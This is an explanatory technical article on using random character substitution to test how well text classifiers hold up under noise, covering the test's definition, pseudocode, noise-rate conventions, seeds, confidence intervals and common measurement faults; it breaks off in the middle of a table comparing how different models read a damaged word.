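# Random character substitution as a robustness test for text classifiers, and how to read the accuracy curves

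## What the test measures

Random character substitution tests how well a text classifier works on damaged text. The tester takes documents with known labels, replaces a chosen share of their characters with random ones, runs the classifier on the result and counts the correct answers. Repeating this with different shares gives an accuracy curve, which plots accuracy against the share of characters replaced.

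### Classifier, score and baseline

A text classifier is a program that gives each document one label from a fixed list. The label may be the sentiment of a film review, the subject of a news story or what a customer wants done. Accuracy is the share of documents that get the right label.

An accuracy figure means little without the chance baseline, which is the score of a classifier that ignores the text, for example by always choosing the most common class. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (Ganesh, Dozier and Seals, 2026) tested 41 freely downloadable language models on several sets of user requests. In one set, ATIS, which consists of questions about air travel, 74.6% of the 500 questions used belong to the class "flight". The models averaged 71.8% accuracy on these questions, lower than a program that always answered "flight" would have scored.

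Accuracy can also be high when a classifier fails on rare classes, so macro-F1 is usually used to expose such failures. Each class has a precision, P (the share of documents given the label that belong to the class), and a recall, R (the share of documents in the class that were given the label). F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R), and macro-F1 is the unweighted average of F1 over all classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. Repushko and Chepel (2026), in *Which papyrus HTR is good enough?* (HTR is handwritten text recognition), needed macro-F1 for the task of separating everyday documents from literature among Greek papyri, because only 3.4% of their test texts are literary. A classifier that always answers "documentary" is 96.6% accurate, but its macro-F1 is 0.491, because its F1 is 0.983 for the documents and zero for the literature.

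Most current classifiers use a tokenizer to split text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, rather than processing it letter by letter. Changing one letter can break a familiar word into several unfamiliar pieces, which is called token fragmentation.

Here is a 40-letter request as it might look at three noise levels. Only the letters can be replaced, so the spaces stay.

| Letters replaced | Text |
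|---|---|
| None | please cancel my hotel booking for friday night |
| 2 (5%) | please canwel my hotel booking for friqay night |
| 6 (15%) | please cjnwel my hotel btokind for friqay nught |
| 12 (30%) | pkeave cjnwel my hoxel btokind foh fliqay nughm |

Random substitution alters a larger share of words than of characters. A six-letter word has a 26% chance of at least one replacement at the 5% level, 62% at 15% and 88% at 30%. In the third line of the example, two of the six letters in "cancel", the word that decides the label, have been replaced.

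### The test defined

The corruption operator, Cₚ, replaces each eligible character in a document with probability p, independently of the others. The replacement is drawn uniformly from a fixed alphabet. The corruption rate p is ambiguous unless the tester specifies which characters are eligible (letters only, or digits, punctuation and spaces too). If the alphabet includes the original character, some replacements change nothing, so with 26 letters and p = 15%, about 14.4% of the letters change.

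The classifier f stays fixed throughout, and nobody retrains it between noise levels. For a document x with correct label y, the test estimates

S(p) = E[ 1{ f(Cₚ(x)) = y } ]

where 1{…} equals 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and E is the average over documents and over random draws of the corruption. S(0) is ordinary accuracy on clean text. In practice one corrupts the whole test set several times, each time with a different noise seed (the number that fixes one random draw), and averages. Macro-F1 is not an average over single documents, so the tester computes it once for each corrupted copy of the test set and then averages the copies. Some classifiers also answer at random to a degree, as language models often do. Khomiakov and Frellsen (2026), in *Noise-Response Calibration*, put that randomness under the same average.

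The formula has a precedent in image recognition. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, defined corruption robustness as expected accuracy over a family of corruptions such as blur, fog and sensor noise, each weighted by approximately how often it occurs in the world. Uniform random substitution doesn't reflect real error frequencies, because no keyboard or scanner produces every wrong letter equally often. S(p) is therefore an average over a process that the tester invented. Khomiakov and Frellsen similarly caution that passing their own noise test shows robustness only to the family of noise tested.

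Hendrycks and Dietterich also define a measure of the share of inputs on which the classifier gives the same answer before and after the disturbance. This measure is easy to confuse with S(p), but it needs no correct labels and counts an unchanged wrong answer as a success.

Because S(p) is an average, it also doesn't show how errors are distributed across documents and random draws. A score of 80% at some noise level may come from a classifier that always gets the same 80% of the documents right, or from one that gets every document right in four draws out of five. The difference matters to a user whose documents each arrive once, with one set of errors.

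The test also assumes that the label y remains correct however much of x is replaced. *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2021) describes this as a common assumption in work on small text changes, and cites evidence that it fails for a significant portion of examples from several existing techniques, because either the correct label changed or human raters disagreed about it. *Finite-context Indexing of Restricted Output Space for NLP Models Facing Noisy Input* (2023) argues that it is unreasonable to expect a model to give the original answer when noise may stop people from understanding the text.

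Under random substitution, the assumption is true of the source document but doubtful for the damaged text. The customer who typed the request above did want to cancel, so y is still the correct label for the original, but a reader may not be able to recover it from the damaged version. At low p, a fall in accuracy mostly reflects classifier errors that a person would have avoided. At high p, it increasingly reflects lost information that no reader could recover, and the curve does not show where this shift happens.

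### Tests that resemble it

"Robustness to noise" covers several experiments, and their results are not interchangeable.

Some studies put the noise into the training data. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) compared the effects of wrong labels and typos in the examples used to fine-tune three language models. With clean examples, the small model Qwen2 reached 94.4% accuracy on the sentiment of reviews. At the 40% noise level, its accuracy fell to 57.7% with wrong labels but stayed at 94.2% with typos. These figures measure how bad training examples affect a model, not how a finished classifier handles a damaged document, which is all that S(p) measures.

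Typo simulation also corrupts the input, but it is meant to resemble human typing errors. *Beyond Semantics* (2026), a study of mental health prediction, altered each character with a fixed probability between 5% and 25%, choosing at random between deletion, insertion, substitution and swapping. Inserted and substituted letters came from neighbouring keys. The horizontal axis of such a curve looks the same as that of a random substitution curve, but the type of corruption is different. *Benchmarking Popular Classification Models' Robustness to Random and Targeted Corruptions* (2020) classifies neighbouring-key errors as spelling errors and random characters as noise.

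Adversarial tests search for the edits that do the most harm. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as an average over corruptions, and adversarial robustness as a minimum over all perturbations within a small budget. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) ran both kinds of test on classifiers of short spoken-style requests. One test put random typos in 5%, 10% or 20% of the words, and the other searched for typos to add one at a time until the decision changed. A few well-placed typos were enough to overturn confident decisions. A good accuracy curve under random substitution therefore doesn't show that a spam filter can withstand someone trying to get past it, because the harmful edits are too rare among random draws to change the average much.

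### From character flips to pretrained models

Researchers were interested in the problem before this test existed. In *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*, Sperduti and Moreo (2025) trace that interest back through work on scanned text, emails and call-centre transcripts. They note that some early studies found misspellings were not a major obstacle to classifying well-edited documents by topic. They credit the revival of interest partly to a handful of papers from the late 2010s, one of which used random substitution in almost exactly the form defined above.

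In *How Robust Are Character-Based Word Embeddings in Tagging and MT*, Heigold, Neumann and van Genabith (2017) corrupted clean text in three ways: swapping neighbouring letters, scrambling the inner letters of every word, and "character flips". A flip replaces a character, at a pre-set rate, with one drawn uniformly from the character set, excluding special symbols such as the end-of-text mark. The character set was large, so at a 10% rate "card" could become "car¿" and "transaction" could become "tran&awtion". They called synthetic data "clearly suboptimal" but used it because it was easy to get and let them control the type and density of errors.

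One of the two tasks they tried the flips on was morphological tagging, in which a program classifies each word by its part of speech and grammatical form. With 10% of characters flipped, the accuracy of a character-level neural tagger trained on clean English fell from about 95% to about 80%. The other two kinds of damage lowered it by similar amounts. For German, they plotted tagging accuracy against the share of characters flipped, an early example of the accuracy curves this test produces.

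The other task was translation from German to English, which they scored with BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human reference translation. They compared a system that read the German as subword pieces with one that read it as characters.

| Damage to the German text | BLEU, subword input | BLEU, character input |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.6 | 30.7 |
| 5% swaps | 19.8 | 25.0 |
| 5% flips | 16.1 | 21.7 |
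| All words scrambled | 3.6 | 5.4 |

The subword system was slightly better on clean text but clearly worse on damaged text. With one character in twenty flipped, the subword system kept 51% of its clean score and the character system kept 71%. The ranking of two systems on clean text can therefore reverse under noise, which is much of the reason for running such a test. Heigold, Varanasi and colleagues published the conference version in 2018 with the same numbers.

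Researchers then applied the method to pretrained models, which learn from large amounts of general text before being adapted to a task. Kumar, Makhija and Gupta (2020), in *Noisy Text Data*, tested BERT, then the standard model of this kind, on film reviews. F1 was 0.93 on clean reviews, 0.62 with 10% of the characters replaced and 0.41 at 22.5%. These figures are not quite a random substitution curve, because the researchers replaced characters with neighbouring keys and added the noise before splitting the data into training and test sets, so BERT also trained on damaged text. That makes the steep fall harder to explain, since Heigold and colleagues had found that training on noise helps.

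Moradi and Samwald (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, extended the comparison to four models and five tasks. On a set of questions sorted by type, replacing letters with those on neighbouring keys lowered BERT's score from 90.4 to 76.1 and the older ELMo's from 84.8 to 74.7. BERT's lead therefore shrank from 5.6 points to 1.4.

The uniform version is still in use. Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, replaced characters with uniformly random ones at 13 rates from zero to 50%, across dozens of language models.

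### Why people use it, and what they want to know

The main attraction of random substitution is that it takes little work. Kumar and colleagues point out that collecting naturally damaged text at several controlled noise levels takes a great deal of human work. A short program can corrupt any labelled test set in seconds, and the tester doesn't need access to the model's internals.

The test also works in any alphabet because it needs only a list of characters. A keyboard simulation needs a layout and a definition of neighbouring keys for every script. *TokSuite* (2025), a multilingual comparison of tokenizers, had to define keyboard errors for Chinese separately, using characters that sound alike or sit close together on the layout. Repushko and Chepel included a substitutions-only condition in their work on ancient Greek, whose scribes did not use keyboards.

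Finally, uniform substitution has only one quantity to adjust, the corruption rate. That rate, the eligible characters and the alphabet fully specify the process. Typo simulators mix several operations in proportions that someone has to choose, so two simulators set to "10%" may corrupt text quite differently.

People who run the test usually have one of three questions in mind. One is which of two models is more robust, and clean accuracy is a poor guide to that. Of the models that Ganesh and colleagues tested on voice-assistant requests, Qwen2-7B-Instruct had the highest clean accuracy, 71.8%, but lost 11.7 points to random typos. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct started at 62.4% and lost 1.3 points. With typos, the two were about equally accurate, at roughly 60% and 61%, a gap of about five requests out of 500 from a single noise seed. Whether the more robust model is the better choice depends on how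 noisy the input will be.

How much noise is acceptable varies a lot with the task. Repushko and Chepel found that their models kept on average 90% of their score on clean text at error rates up to 20% when separating documents from literature, but only at rates up to 7.5% when sorting documents by type and 3% when dating them.

Performance on real input is the hardest thing to predict, because real errors are not spread evenly across the letters. In the same study, output from a handwriting recogniser reduced accuracy less than synthetic noise with the same number of errors did.

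## Building and running the test

A test run needs a finished classifier and a labelled test set that played no part in its training. The tester then works through six steps:

1. Fix the classifier, its preprocessing and its settings. Score it on the clean test set and note the chance baseline.
2. Choose the alphabet, the eligible characters, the corruption rates and the noise seeds.
3. Corrupt the raw text, before any cleaning or tokenization, and save one file for each combination of rate and seed. Include a rate of zero.
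4. Count how many characters actually changed in each file.
5. Run every classifier on the same files, and store each prediction with its document identifier, rate and seed.
6. Compute the score at each rate, the drop from the clean score and an interval around that drop.

*Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026), which compares algorithms for training language models, added typos to the raw text before tokenization and then kept the files fixed, so every model read the same examples.

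The corruption itself takes a few lines:

```
LETTERS = "abcdefghijklmnopqrstuvwxyz"

corrupt(text, doc_id, p, seed):
    rng = new random generator, seeded with (seed, doc_id)
    result = ""
    for c in text:
        u = rng.uniform(0, 1)
        r = rng.choice(LETTERS without c)
        if c in LETTERS and u < p:
            result = result + r
        else:
            result = result + c
    return result

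for seed in seeds:
    for p in rates:
        for doc in test_set:
            save corrupt(doc.text, doc.id, p, seed)
```

The random generator starts afresh for each document, from the noise seed and the document's identifier. A document therefore gets the same errors whatever order the program reads the files in, and removing one document leaves the others as they were. Repushko and Chepel also tie their draws to the document identifier. (Python's built-in hash of a string changes between sessions by default, so it makes a bad seed.)

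The seed does not depend on the corruption rate, and the function draws u and r for every character, even those it leaves unchanged, so every letter that changes at 5% also changes at 10%, and to the same replacement. Nesting the noise removes some of the jitter between neighbouring points on the curve, because each level only adds errors to those at the level below. But one unlucky draw affects the whole curve, so several seeds are still necessary.

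### Choices that define the noise

The obvious replacement alphabet for English is the 26 letters, preserving case. *How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a larger one containing digits, letters in both cases and common punctuation, and also tested replacements drawn only from neighbouring keys. At the same 30% rate, random characters did more damage. On a scale where 0 means identical, the output of GPT-2, an older language model, differed from its clean output by 0.88 on average with random characters and 0.80 with neighbouring keys.

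The size of the replacement set can matter too. Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation*, inserted invisible characters into school mathematics problems. Qwen3-30B solved 67.1% of them when the inserted character was always the same, and 2.2% when it came from a set of 256. These figures are for insertion and don't carry over to substitution, but anyone who widens the alphabet should expect a different curve. The letters of the language are the safer default, since digits and symbols inside words also test how the tokenizer treats them.

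Letting a character replace itself has a smaller effect. It lowers a nominal 10% substitution rate to 9.6% with 26 letters and to 9% with ten digits. The pseudocode excludes the original character from the draw, as do Repushko and Chepel.

Letting spaces be replaced changes the test a good deal, because a letter in place of a space joins two words. In a text of five-letter words with p = 10%, 41% of the words contain a changed letter if only letters can change. If spaces can change too, 52% of the words have a changed letter or a lost boundary (1 − 0.9⁷). Adding the space to the replacement alphabet as well would split words in two. Whether digits and punctuation can change matters when the label depends on them, as it might in sorting invoices by amount. Line breaks and structural marks should normally stay unchanged. Repushko and Chepel never edit a line break or the mark that stands for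 lost papyrus.

Some studies exempt whole words. Zhuo and colleagues edit only words of three or more English letters. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (Ryu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study of language models as judges of social bias, also adds typos only to words of three or more characters. *Benchmarking Popular Classification Models' Robustness to Random and Targeted Corruptions* exempts stopwords such as "the" and "at", on the grounds that they contribute little to a document's meaning. Under rules like these, a rate of 100% leaves part of the text unchanged.

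The tester must also choose between an independent draw for each letter and an exact number of edits per document. Independent draws match the definition of Cₚ, but the damage then varies from document to document. At p = 5%, the 40-letter hotel request in the previous section would have exactly two letters changed only 28% of the time, none 13% of the time, and four or more 14% of the time. This variation averages out over a large test set.

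Repushko and Chepel used an exact number of edits because they wanted to compare their noise with the measured error rate of a handwriting recogniser. They fixed the total for the whole test set and divided it among the documents in proportion to length. They placed the edits on random letters that were not next to each other, because neighbouring edits can partly cancel. For example, three substitutions turn "abc" into "bcx", but so do two edits (delete the "a", add an "x"), and the character error rate (CER) counts the smaller number. Their program therefore checked every document and redrew any line where the edit distance fell short of the intended number, which happened in 0.4% of test documents at 5% CER and in 6% at 20%.

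Setting an exact number of edits per text distorts the edit rate in short texts, because the number has to be rounded to a whole edit. At 5%, a 12-letter text should get 0.6 of an edit. Ordinary rounding gives it one, an actual rate of 8.3%, and gives an 8-letter text none. Among the papyri, no text under 20 letters received any edits at 1% or 2%, and 42% of these texts received none at 5%. An accuracy curve for short texts would look reassuringly flat at low rates simply because most of the texts were unchanged. In texts of 100 letters or more, the actual rate was within 0.1 percentage points of the nominal rate. Independent draws avoid this bias, and so does random rounding, which turns 0.6 of an edit into one edit in 60% of draws and none in the rest.

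### What a published noise rate counts

Studies use "noise rate", "intensity" and p for very different quantities. Some count characters, some count words, and others use more unusual units.

Hassan, Wong and Woh (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, imitate scanning errors in biomedical abstracts, making longer tokens less likely to get an error. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), on how language models recover from damaged input, measures the noise rate over tokens from the model's own tokenizer. *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models* (2026), on models compressed to save memory, alters a fixed number of words in each prompt, or every word if the prompt has fewer. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) counts each product name as a whole, either with noise or without.

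| Study | What the rate counts | Levels | What happens to each chosen unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tao and colleagues | Characters | 0–50% | A uniformly random character replaces it |
| *Beyond Semantics* | Characters | 5–25% | Deletion, insertion, substitution or swap, with new letters from neighbouring keys |
| Repushko and Chepel | Edits as a share of letters, exact | 1–50% | Substitution, insertion or deletion, in the ratio 3:1:1 |
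| Zhuo and colleagues | Words of three or more letters | 30–100% | Four edits, one after another |
| Ryu and colleagues, typos | Words of three or more characters | 10–100% | Neighbouring-key substitution, swap or deletion |
| Hassan and colleagues | Tokens, each with probability 0.15/√length | One level | Substitution, deletion or insertion, in the ratio 2:1:1 |
| *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, misspellings | Tokenizer pieces | 10–100% | Shuffled inner letters in the words affected |
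| *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models* | Words per prompt | 4 or 16 | Various character and word edits |
| *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* | Whole product names | 30% or 60% | Character-level noise, with some joined words |

Results are especially hard to interpret when the test alters a fixed number of words, because 16 words are 80% of a 20-word prompt but 8% of a 200-word one.

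Even within one study, the same p can produce different amounts of damage. Ryu and colleagues note that their p is the chance that the program attempts an edit, and they also measured the share of tokens that actually changed. At p = 30%, that share ranged from 16% when the noise removed punctuation and capitals to 47% when it combined three kinds of damage. This is why the procedure includes step 4.

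Mixed edits also make results harder to compare with those from substitution alone. In *Beyond Semantics*, one possible edit swaps two characters, which counts as two edits in the CER. If the four kinds of edit are equally likely, a nominal rate of 10% gives a CER of up to about 12.5%. Reporting the measured CER alongside the nominal rate would resolve most such questions.

### Converting between characters and words

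For random substitution there is a simple way to get from one unit to the other. A word of L letters stays intact only if all L letters do, which has probability (1 − p)^L. So the share of words altered, w, is

w = 1 − (1 − p)^L

and, turned round,

p = 1 − (1 − w)^(1/L).

Altering 40% of five-letter words requires p = 1 − 0.6^(1/5), or about 9.7%. Altering 70% requires p = 1 − 0.3^(1/5), or about 21%. The table gives the share of words altered at some common rates, assuming every replacement differs from the original letter.

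| p | 3-letter words | 5-letter words | 8-letter words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6% | 10% | 15% |
| 5% | 14% | 23% | 34% |
| 10% | 27% | 41% | 57% |
| 20% | 49% | 67% | 83% |

Real texts mix short and long words, but the average length still gives a fair estimate of the share of words altered. If half the words have two letters and half have eight, p = 10% alters 38% of them, compared with 41% if all have five.

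The conversion matches the number of words altered, but not how heavily each one is altered. At p = 21%, an altered five-letter word has about 1.5 wrong letters on average. Zhuo and colleagues make four edits in every word they choose, so their 70% level is far harsher than random substitution at 21%. In their tests, Qwen3-30B solved 94.1% of the mathematics problems on clean text, but only 1.1% when all eligible words were altered with all four edits. When they applied just one of the four kinds of edit, performance fell by no more than 40%, even with every eligible word altered.

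The conversion to p can also hide which words are altered most often. In the scheme of Hassan and colleagues, a five-letter token has a 6.7% chance of an error, which corresponds to p of about 1.4%. The chance is 7.5% for a four-letter token and 5% for a nine-letter one, whereas random substitution at p = 1.4% would alter about 5% of four-letter words and 12% of nine-letter ones. Long technical terms, which often determine the topic of a biomedical abstract, are therefore altered less often than short words in their scheme but more often under random substitution. The low noise level also helps to explain why the macro-F1 of their classifier fell only from 0.773 to 0.765.

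### Rates, seeds and shared files

The rates should be close together at the low end, where most real input lies and where the number of damaged words grows fastest. Repushko and Chepel used 14 levels above zero, six of them at 10% or below (1, 2, 3, 5, 7.5 and 10%). A test that started at 5% would have missed the 3% limit on their dating task. A word-based scale can look coarser than it is, because the lightest level in Ryu and colleagues' study, 10% of words, corresponds to a p of only about 2% for five-letter words.

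A reasonable default set of substitution rates is 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 7.5, 10, 15, 20, 30 and 50%. With five seeds and 1,000 documents, this takes about 50,000 classifications per model, which is trivial for a small classifier but expensive for a large language model. A tester who needs to cut costs can drop the rates above 20% first, since they mostly show where the curve flattens out.

If a study averages over corruption rates, the choice of rates affects the result. *Beyond Clean Text* (2026), on detecting events in Bangla text, gives each model a single noisy score. Half of the score is the average macro-F1 over all the word corruption rates tested, and the other half comes from speech-recognition errors. Adding one severe rate would lower every model's score and could change their order, a problem that reporting whole curves avoids.

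The number of seeds needed depends on how many documents are borderline. Suppose that at some noise level 100 of 1,000 documents are borderline, meaning that the classifier gets each one right in half of all draws, and that it always classifies the rest the same way. The accuracy then varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and the average of five seeds has a standard deviation of 0.2 points. In a test set of 100 documents with the same share of borderline ones, the standard deviation would be 1.6 points for a single seed and 0.7 for the average of five.

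The number of random seeds varies between studies. Repushko and Chepel used three, and *Benchmarking Popular Classification Models' Robustness to Random and Targeted Corruptions* averaged three random runs. Tao and colleagues used one seed for their main curves, each averaged over at least 1,000 inputs, and reported that a new seed changed the result by less than 0.3% in relative terms. They used ten seeds for a sensitive comparison of models before and after training. In an appendix to the same study, they report variation between seeds of about 2.3% for one score on 1,379 sentence pairs. The two figures seem inconsistent unless they describe different averages. It is safer to run three seeds at one moderate noise level and use the spread to decide how many the full test needs.

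Every model should get the same corrupted files. Otherwise, one model may score higher partly because it happened to get easier errors. Ryu and colleagues gave all their judges the same responses, and Repushko and Chepel saved and released 576 fixed sets of corrupted texts. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* sets its rate in tokenizer pieces, which makes it harder to give every model the same corruption. Tokenizers split text differently, so the same 30% can select a different amount of text for each model. Characters are a better unit for comparing models.

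### Controls for shortcuts

Random substitution never changes the length of a text. If only letters are eligible, word lengths, punctuation, digits and line breaks also stay the same at every noise level. A classifier that relies on any of these will look robust even if it handles corrupted words poorly. For instance, if complaints are longer than compliments in the test set, a classifier can do quite well at p = 50% using length alone.

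Repushko and Chepel checked whether line lengths, which the noise leaves unchanged, could explain their results in separating documents from literature. They trained an extra model only on line-length statistics. It scored a macro-F1 of 0.57 at every noise level, against a chance baseline of 0.49, while the models that read the text scored between 0.87 and 0.90 without noise. Layout therefore explains little of the result. They did not measure how well the marks for lost papyrus, which the noise also leaves unchanged, predict the class.

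A second control needs no extra model. If a letter can't replace itself, then at p = 25/26, or about 96%, every letter in the text is completely random. Any score clearly above the chance baseline at this rate must come from something other than the letters. A score at chance doesn't show that the classifier ignores length, because it might use length on readable text and still give every scrambled text the same label. The model trained on lengths alone is therefore the more sensitive check.

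The noise may also favour one type of model. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* tested this by regenerating its synthetic product names from the same seed and random draws, changing only the noise process. With errors inside words, a small neural network came second among the models. With noise that deleted or repeated whole words, three simpler models that work with words beat it by 0.2 to 0.3 points. A ranking under random substitution may also depend on the type of noise, so a second noise process is worth running before anyone picks a model because of a small lead.

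### Error bars

Suppose a classifier sorts 1,000 customer messages into two classes. It gets 950 right on clean text and 910 right at p = 5%, so accuracy falls from 95% to 91%. (The case is invented.) The stored predictions show what happened to each message:

| | Right at p = 5% | Wrong at p = 5% | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on clean text | 900 | 50 | 950 |
| Wrong on clean text | 10 | 40 | 50 |
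| Total | 910 | 90 | 1,000 |

The noise made 50 correct predictions wrong and 10 wrong predictions correct. Corrections like these are normal because random substitutions sometimes change a wrong prediction, and with only two classes, any such change makes it correct.

The drop is 4 points, but another sample of messages would give a slightly different figure. Because the same messages appear in both runs, the uncertainty depends only on the answers that changed. With n documents, l answers lost and g gained, the standard error of the drop is

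SE = √[ ( (l + g)/n − ((l − g)/n)² ) / n ].

Here the standard error of the drop is √[(0.06 − 0.0016)/1,000], or 0.76 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about ±1.5 points, so the 95% confidence interval for the drop is 2.5 to 5.5 points.

A tester who kept only the two accuracy figures would have to treat them as coming from separate samples. The standard error of the difference would then be √[(0.95 × 0.05 + 0.91 × 0.09)/1,000], or 1.14 points, and the interval would be ±2.2 points. Narrowing it to ±1.5 points would take about 2,200 messages, whereas storing the individual predictions achieves this with the original 1,000.

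The calculation is useful for judging published results. Ganesh and colleagues found that typos lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy by 1.3 points, using 500 requests and one noise seed. If 30 of the model's 500 answers changed, the paired interval would be about ±2.1 points, and the true drop could well be zero. Another of their models lost 25.9 points, far too much to be explained by sampling error. Their finding that models differ widely in robustness is therefore solid, though the exact size of the smallest drops is uncertain.

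With several seeds, the formula needs a small change. Three seeds and 1,000 documents give 3,000 noisy predictions, but they aren't independent, because a message that is hard under one seed tends to be hard under the others. Treating them as independent would shrink the interval in the example to about ±0.9 points, which is too narrow. The standard error should instead be based on one difference per document, which is the clean result (0 or 1) minus the average noisy result over the seeds (0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1). It is the standard deviation of these 1,000 differences, divided by √1,000. The same calculation works for comparing two models, with each document's value being one model's difference minus the other's. The resulting interval doesn't account for the somewhat different noise that three other seeds would have produced.

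The bootstrap covers both sources of uncertainty, and it also works for macro-F1, which has no such simple formula. It imitates repeating the experiment by resampling the results already in hand:

1. Draw 1,000 documents at random from the test set, with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Draw as many seeds as there are, also with replacement.
3. Compute the clean score, the noisy score and the drop for this selection.
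4. Repeat at least 1,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the drops.

Each repetition should use the same selection of documents at every noise level and for every model, so that the comparisons are paired. Repushko and Chepel did this with 1,000 repetitions. They resampled documents and seeds together, reused each selection at every error rate, and based their threshold rules on the resulting intervals.

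With only three seeds, the bootstrap has little to resample and understates the variation between seeds by about a third on average. It also can't account for sources of variation that the experiment held fixed. Repushko and Chepel note that their intervals leave out differences between training runs, so a claim about a type of model, rather than one trained copy, requires testing several trained copies.

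A large test set doesn't guarantee a clear answer either. Hassan and colleagues evaluated 10,000 abstracts and used 5,000 repetitions to check whether a spelling corrector helped their classifier on noisy text. It raised macro-F1 by 0.0063, with a 95% interval from 0.0001 to 0.0122. They call this statistically robust, but the lower end is barely above zero. Their headline figure is that the corrector recovered about 80% of the loss. Since the loss was only 0.0078, the interval for that figure runs from about 1% to over 150%. The noise was too mild to cause much loss, and a stronger level would have made a better experiment.

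### Faults and their signs

The easiest fault to detect is a zero-noise run that differs from the clean run. At p = 0 the corruption function should return the original text unchanged, but often it also tidies up spaces, changes the encoding of accented letters or lower-cases everything. Tao and colleagues had this problem when testing a different kind of noise, the removal of whole words. Their procedure also normalised spaces, so comparing its output with the raw sentences exaggerated the differences between models. They solved this by computing the clean reference on text with the same normalised spaces.

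Some generators make certain changes at every noise level. The "informal" noise of Ryu and colleagues always turns "don't" into "dont", whatever the value of p. Their punctuation-removing noise also lower-cases texts, but only once p reaches 30%. A sudden step in a curve at 30% might therefore come from the generator rather than the classifier's tolerance. If the zero-noise files are identical to the originals but the predictions differ, the classifier's output varies for the same input, as a language model's can, and the tester needs to measure that variation first.

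Truncation is harder to notice because most classifiers silently ignore tokens past a fixed limit. Damaged words usually break into more tokens than intact ones, so a document that fitted on clean text may no longer fit. If 400 tokens grow to 560 and the limit is 512, the last 48 are cut. The classifier then has to work with both missing text and damaged letters, and the curve doesn't separate the two effects. Chan and colleagues cut their inputs to 128 tokens and warn that, for character noise, their comparison of the model's internal states mixes the effect of the noise with the effect of shifted tokens.

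If truncation is affecting the results, accuracy falls more on long documents than on short ones, when it would normally fall less. You can check by logging the number of tokens and the share of documents over the limit at every noise level. *Beyond Clean Accuracy* (2026), which compares BERT with a model that reads text as an image, measures how typos affect both input length and accuracy. If many documents exceed the limit, the simplest fix is to shorten all documents before adding noise, so that even the noisiest versions fit.

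Random substitution can also lengthen the input to models that read bytes. An ordinary English letter takes one byte and an accented or Greek letter takes two, so replacing English letters with accented or Greek ones makes the text longer. Replacing Greek letters with other Greek letters doesn't change the length.

Preprocessing may remove the noise before it reaches the classifier. *Benchmarking Popular Classification Models' Robustness to Random and Targeted Corruptions* strips punctuation from its documents before adding the noise, which includes special symbols, as in "prob\*em". In the opposite order, the cleaning step would delete the asterisk and leave "probem", which has a missing letter instead of a wrong one. If the replacement alphabet includes capitals, lower-casing can completely undo a change from "e" to "E". A spelling corrector would repair much of the remaining noise.

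A suspiciously flat curve is the usual sign that text cleaning is removing the substituted characters, especially if the curve falls when the alphabet contains only lowercase letters. Whether the flatness is a fault depends on what is being tested. A company testing its whole system should leave the cleaning in place, since real input will pass through it too. Someone comparing classifiers should print a few dozen texts exactly as they reach the tokenizer and count the changed characters again there.

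## How changed letters become lost evidence

A text classifier learns to associate pieces of text with labels. Depending on the model, the pieces may be words, parts of words or single characters. Random substitution lowers accuracy mainly by changing pieces that the model associates with the right label.

### How many strings survive

The previous section gave the chance that a whole word stays intact. The same formula holds for any run of n letters, such as the stem "cancel" in "cancelled" or an n-gram (a string of n consecutive characters that a model uses as a feature). The share left intact is

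(1 − p)^n.

| p | 3-letter strings intact | 5-letter strings intact | 8-letter strings intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97% | 95% | 92% |
| 5% | 86% | 77% | 66% |
| 10% | 73% | 59% | 43% |
| 20% | 51% | 33% | 17% |
| 30% | 34% | 17% | 6% |

Long strings are the most likely to be damaged. An eight-letter string is less likely to survive a 10% substitution rate than a three-letter string is to survive a 20% rate. The exponent in the survival formula counts only characters that can be changed, so a space that can't change doesn't lower the odds. The formula also assumes that errors occur independently. If they cluster, more strings stay intact than it predicts.

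The same share of strings survives in short and long texts, but fewer survive in a short one. At p = 20%, if every word has five letters, about four words survive in a 12-word message and about 164 in a 500-word article. These lengths are realistic. *SenTest* (Chavan, Patankar and colleagues, 2023) gives an average of 10 words for the questions in one standard test set and 421 words for the BBC news articles in another.

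Four words may be enough to classify the message, but only if they indicate its label. An eight-letter word survives 17% of the time, so if the label depends on one such word, the evidence is usually lost. If the article contains 20 eight-letter words that point to its topic, an average of 3.4 survive, and the chance of losing all 20 is about 2.5%. Long texts tend to withstand noise because they repeat the evidence for their topic. Length doesn't help much without that repetition, so a 500-word letter that states what the customer wants in only one sentence is about as fragile as that sentence.

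Repushko and Chepel make the same argument about papyri. A text of 500 letters at 20% CER still contains about 250 intact three-letter strings, five times as many as a 50-letter fragment with no errors. They also tested missing lines and found that, in sorting documents by type, losing 30% of the lines hurt performance about as much as a CER of 10%. The formula predicts roughly this, because removing 30% of the lines leaves about 70% of the strings, while a 10% error rate leaves 73% of the three-letter strings and 59% of the five-letter ones.

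This arithmetic assumes that a document is a set of separate cues whose order doesn't matter. Classifiers built on modern language models often seem to do little more than count such cues, although the models are capable of more. Chavan and colleagues shuffled the words in their test documents, which made many of the documents unreadable. The classifiers' accuracy dropped considerably but stayed well above chance, and the researchers concluded that the classifiers rely on keywords and act as n-gram detectors.

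### What each kind of model reads

The same wrong letter does different damage depending on the units a model reads. Here is the word "nature" with its "r" changed to an "e":

| The model reads | "nature" | "natuee" |
|---|---|---|
| Whole words | nature | unknown word |
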